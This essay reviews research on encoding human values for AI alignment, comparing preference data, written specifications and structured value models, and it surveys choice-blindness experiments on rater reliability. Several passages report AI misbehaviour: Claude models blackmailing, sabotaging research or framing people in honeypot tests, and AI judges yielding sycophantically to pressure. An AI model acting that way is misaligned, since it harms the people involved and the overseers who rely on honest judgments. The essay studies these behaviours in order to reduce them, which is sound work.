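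London and Heidari apply two standards to an AI system that affects a person. The first is a minimum level of certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, to which everyone has a right regardless of what they want. The system must leave the person able to reach at least one life above that minimum. London and Heidari acknowledge that this condition is weak, since a system could remove most of the person's options and still satisfy it.

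The other standard is her considered plan of life, which they distinguish from "mundane preferences". In this plan, each possible list of functionings has a separate mark for each of her goals. Suppose the student with the exam has two goals, becoming a nurse and being a good brother, and three ways to spend the evening. The marks in this example are invented.

| Evening | Nursing | Family |
|---|---|---|
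| Works through the method with the assistant | 8 | 5 |
| Copies the solutions and visits his sister | 3 | 7 |
| Copies the solutions and plays games | 3 | 4 |

The evening of games is worse than the visit for one goal and no better for the other, so his plan rules it out, although he may feel like doing it. An assistant that helped him towards it would satisfy a mundane preference. London and Heidari think this is harmless when someone is choosing between two kinds of pencil, but regard it as a breakdown in a person's agency when the choice is momentous. The plan doesn't rank the other two evenings, so it gives the assistant no reason to withhold the solutions if he means to visit his sister. Some other part of the model would have to address the cheating, and the model mentions norms only as social conditions that affect what a person can do.

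This model departs less from preferences than it seems to. London and Heidari call the marks an "incomplete preference relation", and a plan counts only if it is well informed and considered, as in informed-preference theories of welfare. A defender of preferences could accept all of this as a partial order over lives. The basic minimum is different, because a person is entitled to it even if she would rather have something else. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and do not currently intend it to be turned into software that checks compliance automatically. For now, its users would be an assistant's designers, not the assistant.

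### Arguments that attack one another

A computer could more easily use a graph of arguments. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, extends a model that represents only which arguments attack which others. He adds the value that each argument promotes or defends, and a ranking of the values. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher. In his example, one person supports raising income tax for the sake of equality, and another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point without changing their mind. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) calls such a ranking an "audience", since different listeners may rank the same values differently.

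Here is a small graph for the exam, with the value of each argument in brackets:

- **P:** Give the student the solutions, because how he studies is his decision (autonomy).
- **Q:** Withhold them, because copied answers are unfair to other students (fairness).
- **R:** The exam is an old one, so no other student loses anything (fairness).

P and Q attack each other, and R attacks Q:

P ⇄ Q ← R

| Arguments in the graph | Fairness ranks higher | Autonomy ranks higher |
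|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Withhold the solutions | Give the solutions |
| P, Q and R | Give the solutions | Give the solutions |

The answer depends on the ranking only if R is absent. R and Q concern the same value, so R defeats Q under either ranking, which leaves nothing to defeat P. Bench-Capon calls an argument that survives every ranking "objectively acceptable". This main result of his is useful for AI systems that serve people with different values, because it shows that some disputes have an answer everyone can accept without first agreeing on what matters most.

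But "objectively" is too strong a word. Suppose someone adds argument S, that the student will learn more if he tries the questions first (learning), and S attacks P. Anyone who ranks learning above autonomy must now reject P, while someone with the opposite ranking can agree that S is true and still give him the solutions. P's status therefore depends on which arguments people have thought to include. The ranking is also crude, because the graph doesn't represent how much of each value is at stake. If fairness ranks above autonomy, the slightest unfairness defeats even the strongest claim of autonomy.

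### Values written as text

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads an earlier version as a five-level chain of command, which settles whose instructions prevail when they conflict, plus specific rules for safety and performance. In Anthropic's original constitutional method, a language model compares answers against a list of principles, and the developer then trains the assistant on those comparisons.

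Edelman and colleagues argue that text of this kind gives no reliable basis for reasoning. A system told only to "be helpful to users" can reach three different conclusions about the student's request, and they think it will choose whichever most resembles its training data. It has to interpret the principle again in every new context, with no guarantee of consistency. If developers add "but be safe", the system may start refusing all medical questions. If it still gives harmful advice, they cannot easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined the two badly. Edelman and colleagues add that asking the user what he means only postpones the problem, because a system with no account of what a value is cannot tell when it has received an adequate answer.

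They also think text is too permissive a format for values. People asked for their values may reply with slogans like "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values", which can signal political allegiance or stand for a complex view about safety or children. The text of a long conversation may also include ideas that the assistant suggested and the user merely accepted.

The criticism is fair for "be helpful to users", which gives no reasons, but weaker for a specification that gives reasons for its rules. For example, a specification could say, "Do not write answers that a student will hand in as graded work. Grades should show what each student can do, and students learn by doing the work. If the work is ungraded, only the learning matters." A model that understood this could treat the practice sheet differently from the exam, even though the passage is ordinary text.

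Edelman and colleagues partly concede the point. They exempt law from their criticism, although it is also text, because it includes interpretive procedures, precedent and obligations attached to roles. A specification with a chain of command and stated reasons somewhat resembles law. Their comparison still lists OpenAI's Model Spec as a plain case of values-as-text. They cite the May 2024 version, which OpenAI has since substantially revised.

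Developers can also check whether a model follows a written text. OpenAI has tested its models against its Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. The company says some improvement was to be expected, because the document had changed since it trained the older models. OpenAI was testing its own products, and the tests measure behaviour only in chosen cases. Edelman and colleagues ask for proof that a system will never do a certain thing, which these tests don't provide.

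### Are structured models more than careful text?

The table runs the exam through all three representations, using a short text without reasons.

| | Preferences | Values-as-text | Thick model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer stores | Most raters preferred B (the method) to A (the solutions) | "Be helpful, but do not help users cheat" | Students do graded exams unaided, so that grades are fair and students learn |
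| The exam counts | Explains the method, because replies like B score higher | Explains the method, if the model regards sending solutions as cheating | Explains the method, because both reasons apply |
| The exam is an old one, for practice | Still explains the method, unless the data include such cases | Probably gives the solutions, since nobody is cheating | Fairness no longer applies, so it asks only what would help him learn |
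| He wants his own answers checked before he hands them in | Depends on whether raters saw similar requests | Has to decide whether checking is cheating | Has to decide whether checking is aid |
| What a critic can inspect | The pairs and the raters' choices | The sentence | The norm and each reason for it |

The request for checking is hard to judge with either the thick model or the text, because "aid" needs interpreting as much as "cheating" does. The reasons help, since a student whose answers have been checked has an advantage over the others, but a text that stated the same reasons would help just as much. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that text prompts that led models through explicit moral reasoning improved their results on four datasets.

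Structure does help when several considerations interact. Anyone with the argument graph can work out in advance that adding R will change the answer for people who put fairness first. If the considerations were written in prose, a developer would have to run the model to find out. A program can also search a structured model for norms without reasons, or for loops in which each value is ranked as wiser than the next. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop in their moral graph and left its arrows out of the ranking.

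These advantages begin only after somebody has put the situation into the structure. The graph provides no way to discover that the exam is an old one, or that this fact answers the worry about fairness. The moral graph depends on language in the same way. Its criteria are phrases, its contexts are short strings of text that a language model generates, and a language model has to match a conversation to them. If it mistakes a graded exam for practice, it will retrieve the wrong value even from a well-ordered graph. So the structured models built so far put text inside a frame. The frame makes some mistakes easier to find, but the reliability of these models still depends on how well a language model reads.

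### From a model of values to an assistant

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train an assistant on a moral graph. In the first, a language model identifies the context of a conversation, such as advising someone in distress, and the developer retrieves the highest-ranked value for that context. Human raters or another model then judge how well each draft reply fits the criteria on that value's card. In the second, the developer generates a reply for each relevant value and pairs the replies, marking the one from the value the graph ranks as wiser as the winner. A reward model can learn from those pairs.

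Both routes end in scores or comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The thick model changes the standard used for each comparison, and critics can look up that standard. But the reward model still compresses the result into one number, so the assistant may learn something that merely correlates with high scores. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that tying each value to a context will keep a system from pushing any one value too far, though they accept that this could happen within a context.

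An assistant could also consult the graph during a conversation, without further training. In the paper's demonstration, one of the researchers plays a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 selects a card for each turn and bases its reply on it. This illustrates the mechanism but does not test it. The 2024 paper left training for future work, and the researchers did not yet know whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

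Edelman and colleagues grant that little of this exists yet, and the implementations they cite came before their paper. These include the moral graph, simulations in which artificial agents infer a group's norms from behaviour that individual desires do not explain, and a fine-tuning method that Edelman and colleagues interpret as an instance of Velleman's idea of moral progress. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the Meaning Alignment Institute presents the work as a research programme of more than thirty people and promises to publish progress and requests for proposals. Edelman and colleagues leave open, among other questions, how to translate norms written in ordinary language into structures that AI systems can reason about and reliably follow.

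## Do AI systems learn better from reasons and principles than from choices?

Advocates of thick models expect a system to handle a new kind of exam better if it has learned why students do graded exams unaided than if it has learned only that raters prefer B to A. Most experiments so far test the broader claim that reasons and written principles guide a system better in new situations than choices alone do.

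A fair test would train two copies of the same model on comparable data. Both might learn from 1,000 choices by the same raters, with the raters' explanations added for one copy only. Explanations take time to write, so the researchers would have to decide whether "comparable" means the same number of examples or the same cost. The test cases should also differ from the training cases, because a model trained on thousands of cases about take-home exams can handle another one without having learned the reasons behind the choices.

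A fair comparison between learning from principles and learning from choices needs a judge that favours neither. A judge who marks using the principles favours the model that learned from them, and a reward model fitted to raters' choices favours the model that learned from choices. Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Smart and colleagues found so many papers that used language models in place of people that they added a question to their review about whether the researchers had consulted any humans.

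### Training a model on explained behaviour

The most striking results in favour of reasons come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in "honeypots", invented scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. Their three test scenarios let the model blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time.

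The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, kept only those in which the model behaved well, and trained it on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with a temporary instruction that told the model, among other things, to be transparent and to think carefully about its role, and they deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in these transcripts too, but it more often explained its decisions by its ethics and values. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset.

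Both sets of transcripts show the right action, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the reasons. But the instruction could have changed other things about the replies, such as how many options the model considered. The 3% also came from the best of several instructions the researchers tried.

These training scenarios closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues also wrote chats less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice in line with its constitution. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice brought the rate down to about 1%, matching the result from about 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Without the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution,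 the rate was 19%.

None of these models learned from labelled comparisons, so the experiments show that explained good behaviour is better training material than unexplained good behaviour, but provide little evidence on whether it beats preference data. In the most relevant side test, selecting the honeypot transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked worse than selecting them with a language model told what to look for. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model judged appropriate behaviour poorly in such settings. Preferences learned mostly from ordinary chats may therefore transfer badly to scenarios like these, though a preference model fitted to comparisons from the scenarios themselves might have done well. Anthropic was also testing its own models with its own evaluations.

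Reasons do not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens) that describe AI systems choosing well and explain why they avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through the same training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

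On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply have made alignment more salient to the model.

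Anthropic had more success with documents. Training on texts about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two companies' documents had different content, and Anthropic followed its own with harmlessness training, so either difference could explain the results. Reading about its own principles may affect an AI more than reading about another AI's reasons, but nobody has separated these effects in a single experiment.

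### Turning choices into written rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Anthropic's constitutional method by inferring rules from raters' choices. A language model reads a pair of answers along with a rater's choice, and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar rules, keep one from each group, and test how many of the raters' choices each rule reproduces. The most successful rules become the constitution.

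The researchers tested how much is lost when raters' choices are compressed into a constitution, a short list of rules. They used 65 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval, a dataset of general human preferences, to find the rules and 65 others to test them. GPT-4o reproduced 68% of the raters' choices when it followed the constitution and 73% when it picked the better answer without it. GPT-4o could already predict roughly what most people like, and the researchers suspect that the rules led it to overlook subtler considerations.

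They then reversed every label, so that the answer most raters had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of these choices without a constitution and 66% with one. This shows that a short text can convey unusual preferences. But reversing all of GPT-4o's own verdicts would have matched 72% of the reversed labels, so the constitution may have amounted to little more than an instruction to pick the worse answer.

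The constitutions can also explain differences between groups. On 30 choices by people born in one region, agreement rose from 58% to 77%, and the rules suggested that these people liked concise answers. Here the researchers tested the rules on the same choices they were derived from, so the figure measures how well the rules summarise those choices, not how well they predict new ones.

Written rules are also good at revealing patterns in comparisons. A rule to prefer the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of the relevant choices in AlpacaEval, 72% in another dataset and 62% in a third. A developer who trained a model on these data would probably teach it to write lists without intending to. Findeis and colleagues warn that a rule that matches people's choices may not be the reason for them, and that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. They also say that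 a developer who cares mainly about accuracy may do better with an ordinary reward model.

*Towards Spec Learning* by Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) compares rules with preference training more directly. They turned 20 preference pairs into a page or less of written instructions for one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and trained another copy on up to 1,000 pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both copies and the unmodified model answered up to 100 new prompts from each of seven datasets, and another language model, GLM-5.1, chose the better of each pair of answers. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the version named first in each column heading.

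| Dataset | Rules vs unmodified model | DPO vs unmodified model | Rules vs DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Therapy replies | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average of all seven | 70% | 71% | 75% |

The rules appear to win clearly in the last column, with 50 times less data, but the other two columns show that the rules and DPO improved on the unmodified model by about the same amount. The results on general helpfulness are hard to reconcile, since DPO beat the unmodified model far more often than the rules did but lost to the rules.

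The judge is one likely cause. On 13% to 25% of prompts, depending on the dataset, it preferred answer A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge choosing at random would do this 25% of the time. It agreed with 60% to 70% of the labels in the three datasets where the researchers checked. In an earlier trial with a different language model as judge, the rules won only 29% of comparisons with DPO on general helpfulness.

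The format of the rules also mattered. In preliminary tests on five datasets, rules written as a flowing description of a character beat DPO 70% of the time, compared with 47% for rules in a numbered list. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that written rules suit narrow domains, where a few principles cover most of what people want, and do not propose them as a replacement for preference training when thousands of labels are available. This seems a fair reading of the results, although no human judged any of the answers.

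In both studies, a language model inferred explanations from the raters' choices, using what it had already learned about why people prefer things. Neither study gave a model the raters' own reasons. If such inference works, a choice can reveal more than it seems to, because a system with enough background knowledge can often guess the reasons for it. Its guesses will be worst for unusual people and unusual cases.

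### Letting people correct the inferred reasons

The raters can also check the guesses. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that she likes small classes, not that she prefers names early in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model lacks this background knowledge, so it may attribute her choice to any difference between the options.

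Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each choice, the person sees what the system infers about her and can correct it. Suppose she decides not to tell a manager about a colleague's illness, and the system infers that she loves privacy. She can change "love" to "indifferent" if she acted out of loyalty. The system then looks for the weights θ, one for each dimension, that make the following total as small as possible:

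misfit to her choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The middle term keeps the weights from growing too large when there is little evidence. In the last term, θ̄ stands for the weights that her corrections suggest, and μ sets how strongly they influence what the system learns. If μ is zero, the system learns only from her choices.

In two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted choices the system had not seen better than random dimensions did. People's corrections improved the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. Among the studies discussed here, this is the cleanest evidence for adding reasons, because the system learns from the same choices with and without the corrections, and both versions are tested on the person's other choices, which don't favor either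 method.

But the experiments covered dilemmas and films of kinds people had already judged, so they show little about unfamiliar situations. The dimensions also captured about 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for replies from AI systems, the case that matters most for alignment. A defender of preferences could also cite the result as support, since Wojtowicz and colleagues use reasons to measure preferences better and still aim to predict people's choices.

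### Written standards and their gaps

A developer can also give the principle to the reward model. Ordinary reward models learn one fixed set of preferences from their data. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduced a reward model that takes a written principle as input and scores answers by it. The paper reports that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles, while the new model could follow them without retraining. If that holds up, a university could change its assistant's policy on exam help by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. The evidence comes from a benchmark that the same researchers built, so it needs independent confirmation.

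A rubric breaks the standard into separate items. Findeis and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which developers write simple statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology", and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. A critic can see which items an answer passed. The assistant can also exploit the items, since a mechanical "sorry" passes the apology test as easily as a sincere one. Learned reward models have the same weakness, as the numbered lists suggest, but finding out what the assistant is exploiting takes an investigation.

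Longer specifications have a different problem, because their principles can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports tests of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. For example, a student might ask for exam solutions when the specification tells the assistant both to respect users' decisions and not to help them cheat. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Some of this link is expected, since two opposite answers cannot both comply with a clear rule. But the researchers also found principles that contradicted one another, guidance too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones, and ambiguous wording.

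Because of these gaps, a specification cannot fully replace comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have to decide between them, which gives them considerable discretion over how to rank answers. A company may therefore describe its target as a written text while many of the hardest decisions still depend on which answers raters happened to pick.

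The stress tests do not show that preference data would have done better. Raters also contradict one another, and a reward model averages their contradictions into a score that nobody can interpret. A developer who finds two conflicting sentences can rewrite one of them. But Edelman and colleagues warn that a new sentence can change how a model applies the old ones, so the developer would have to repeat the stress test after each revision. An experiment could check whether a structured model would make such interactions easier to predict.

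### Why developers keep using comparisons

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit easily into probabilistic models of choice. A rater only has to recognise the better answer, without having to know or explain why she prefers it. This matters if people often misdescribe their own motives.

Learning from comparisons is also easy to check. A developer can fit a reward model to 900 choices and see how many of another 100 it predicts. On the AlpacaEval test described above, a small ready-made reward model predicted 65% of raters' choices, and 69% after further training on a few dozen examples. This accuracy is modest, but the developer can measure it. Written principles can be checked the same way, as Findeis and colleagues showed, but only if somebody has collected choices to check them against. A system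 that passes this check can predict what raters pick, which is enough if their preferences are the target. If those preferences are only evidence of something else, the check leaves open whether the system has learned that.

Choices are also easier to pool than explanations. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority of five raters will pick it about 84% of the time. Explanations can't be combined this way until someone decides which ones make the same point, though language models can now do some of that sorting. Pooling removes only errors that raters do not share. If most raters reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, which the textbook lists as a known risk, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

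Cost is a weaker objection to principles now than when people had to be paid to write them. For *Evolution without Large Models* (2025), three people took four hours to write principles for 1,000 examples, or about 43 seconds per example if all three worked throughout. Principles written by a language model worked about as well. These examples tested skills such as mathematics and coding, and principles about values may take longer to agree on. Principles can also be derived from human choices, and Findeis and colleagues spent about $2.20 on model use for each run of their main AlpacaEval experiments doing this. Most of the remaining expense is in collecting the choices, so deriving principles from them adds little to the cost.

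Choosing which pairs to compare also takes thought. Edelman and colleagues point out that to learn whether a person values integrity, someone has to ask about particular conflicts, such as truth against kindness, and only a person who already understands integrity would know to ask about those. A developer can avoid this problem by using whatever prompts users send, but rare conflicts will then seldom appear in the data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that training a model hard on a finite set of comparisons can expose the gaps in what they cover.

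### The missing experiment

These studies compared explained behaviour with unexplained behaviour, or short lists of rules with small amounts of preference training. None tested a thick model of value. Nobody appears to have trained an assistant on structured values, such as those in the moral graph, and compared it at scale with one trained on preferences.

An experiment comparing choices with reasons would need at least three copies of one model. The first would learn from raters' choices, the second from the same choices with the raters' reasons in plain text, and the third from those reasons arranged in a structure. Without the second copy, researchers could not tell whether any improvement came from the structure or from the reasons themselves. Each copy's data should take the same number of hours to collect, because raters could spend the time it takes to write explanations making more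 choices.

The test cases would have to differ from the training cases in ways that change the right answer. For example, a university might start allowing any source in graded exams, or a student might ask to have his finished answers checked before handing them in. Teachers and students who know the university's rules could judge the answers without being told which copy wrote them. They would still disagree about some cases, and the researchers would have to report those separately, because matching the majority on a disputed case shows only that a copy can predict what most judges think.

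## Can people say truly why they chose?

Asking raters for their reasons is worth the time only if the answers contain information that the choices lack. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which people sincerely explain their choices but get the cause wrong, or even explain choices they never made. This is usually called confabulation. A rater may say she preferred the reply that explained the method because the student would learn more, when she chose it because it came first on the screen.

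### Identical stockings and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, suggested that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known example, retold in *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, researchers pretended to run a consumer survey in a shopping mall and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them named position as a reason.

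Any shopper who said that her pair was better than the others was wrong. But the experiment shows an effect on the shoppers as a group. Some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, so nobody can tell which of them were swayed by its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the case because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to report. For example, a shopper might be right that a pair felt softer to her and wrong only about why.

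Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving untrue reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% when every sign of suspicion was counted, including those reported in later interviews. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

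Participants explained choosing faces they had rejected about as well as they explained their real choices. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations had to be false, as when a man who had picked a blonde woman was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one and said he liked her dark hair. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when a man holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile.

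Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation of this result, in which people may also be inventing their ordinary explanations, since these look just like the false ones. The experiment does not establish this, because a true explanation can look just like an invented one.

### Reversed moral opinions

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested people on their moral opinions, which they might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Participants then read out three of the statements and explained their ratings. For two of the three, a hidden paper slip had reversed the meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed, with a 9, that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail ought to be forbidden now saw that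 9 beside a statement that it ought to be permitted.

Participants noticed 41.3% of the reversals immediately, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

People with stronger views on a statement noticed its reversal more often, but participants still missed almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings (from 1 to 9 or from 9 to 1). Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

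### The same trick on paid raters

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on the comparisons that developers collect for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from the HH-RLHF dataset. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the rater the reply she had rejected, labeled it as her choice, and asked her to justify choosing it. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

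Wu then sorted the raters' explanations by which reply they fitted.

| Explanation | Number | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | An objection that this was not the reply the rater had chosen |
| Recalled | 69 (34.5%) | Reasons that fit the reply she had really chosen |
| Accepted | 42 (21%) | Reasons that fit the swapped reply |
| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Vague praise that could fit either reply |

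One rater chose a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. She then justified the other reply, which says Lucifer is a planet, by calling it specific and accurate.

Raters seem to have invented reasons less often than the 91% implies. Only 42 of the 182 undetected swaps, or 23%, produced an explanation drawn from the wrong reply. In 69 cases the rater gave reasons that fitted her real choice, so she seems to have remembered something about it even though she did not object. Generic answers such as "good response, I like it" are useless for training a model on reasons, whether or not the rater noticed the swap.

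This is a small, single-author preprint. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu accepts that human checks would strengthen the results. Wu's raters saw only one reply when they wrote their justifications, while professional rating platforms often keep both on screen. These platforms also don't swap replies after the click, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference data.

### AI judges

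Using language models as judges may not avoid these problems. Wu tested fifteen, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of replies. Each judge chose a reply and explained why. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine of the judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

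The judges had an advantage over people because they could reread their first answer in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons in the first turn, four of the fifteen judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges stayed close to perfect, and one accepted the claim less often. Wu's abstract describes the worst case, with blindness surging from near zero to over 50%.

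In another condition, the experimenter described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median judge gave way 91.4% of the time, though this covers only thirteen judges because a coding error spoiled the condition for two. Giving way under pressure is a form of sycophancy, not a failure to keep track of a choice, since most of these judges had corrected the calm false claim. It matters less where nobody argues with the judge, as when a program collects its verdicts.

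### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also simulated the effect of many wrong labels by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs before training a reward model. Wu then measured the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected replies in a separate test set. The gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

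Accuracy changed little over the same range. DeBERTa picked the preferred reply 0.9 percentage points less often with 10% of labels flipped, and 4.5 points less often with 30% flipped. Wu worries that developers would not notice the damage because they usually monitor accuracy.

A halved gap is less alarming than it sounds. If a share p of raters prefers answer B to answer A, and a random share s of the labels is flipped, the share of labels favouring B becomes

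p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

Suppose 90% of people prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Randomly flipping 18.75% of the labels lowers B's share to 75% and halves the gap to ln 3, or about 1.1. With enough data, random flips at any rate below 50% make a reward model less confident but leave B ahead and don't change the model's ranking.

Labeling errors do more harm when they fall on pairs of replies with close scores. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels on the pairs with the largest score gaps, 23% of DeBERTa's verdicts reversed. Flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps reversed 40%, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. If people are most likely to lose track of their choices when two replies are close, as Wu argues, their errors would tend to fall on the pairs where they do the most harm.

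But Wu chose these error rates for the simulation rather than deriving them from the rater experiment. The closest thing to a measurement of real labels is the fifty raters' 56.1% agreement with the dataset's existing labels, when guessing would give 50%. That could mean unreliable raters, reasonable disagreement, or pairs whose two options were about equally good.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

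In most of these experiments, people count as blind to a swap if they do not mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out that participants were just afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested more directly whether people had noticed the swaps, using cameras to track the pupils of 64 participants in two experiments. Pupils widen when people are surprised or aroused, and the wrong picture should not surprise someone who has not registered the swap.

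In the first experiment, 41 people each chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times. In eight of these trials, the computer showed the rejected picture for five seconds as if it were their choice, then asked them to explain the choice. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. They marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly marked fewer than one pair each on average. Only 10 of the 41 had objected to the first swap, but 31 identified it later.

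The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in 2005, with 23 participants. The participants objected to 60% of the swaps, but afterwards could identify only 20 of the 68 they had not objected to.

In both experiments, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when the participant did not object. Grassi and colleagues found no reliable difference in the amount of widening between swaps that people reported at once and swaps that they let pass. In the experiment with faces, pupils widened even on swaps that people never identified. The first experiment had only 16 usable trials of that kind, too few to show a reliable effect.

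Participants also explained why they had not objected to swaps. Most of those who objected to only some swaps said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten who never objected had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant exclaimed on first seeing a rejected picture, "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing it.

The evidence has gaps. An earlier eye-tracking study also found wider pupils when people let a swap pass, but its researchers attributed this to mental effort without awareness. Someone who has just learned about the trick can also see which picture in a pair she likes and guess that the experimenters gave her the other. Grassi and colleagues grant that such inferences, and differences in how memorable the pictures were, may have affected the marking. Even so, guessing is unlikely to explain 115 correct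 answers out of 138 with so few false alarms.

Other experiments suggest that people often notice more than they say. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the faces experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported only 16.9% of the swaps at once, but 75% of participants had reported some problem by the end of the session. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) used a similar method in Argentina, where people were less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the changes.

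This evidence weakens the case for choice blindness but does not refute it. In the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, participants neither reported nor later identified about a quarter of the swaps. In 2012, Hall and colleagues tried hard to make corrections easy, telling participants that their opinions would not be judged, but more than half still argued against their own earlier opinions. The effect seems strongest when people choose between options that are similar, unfamiliar or unimportant to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and another in which people caught nearly all the changes to their own answers about misconduct such as cheating in an exam.

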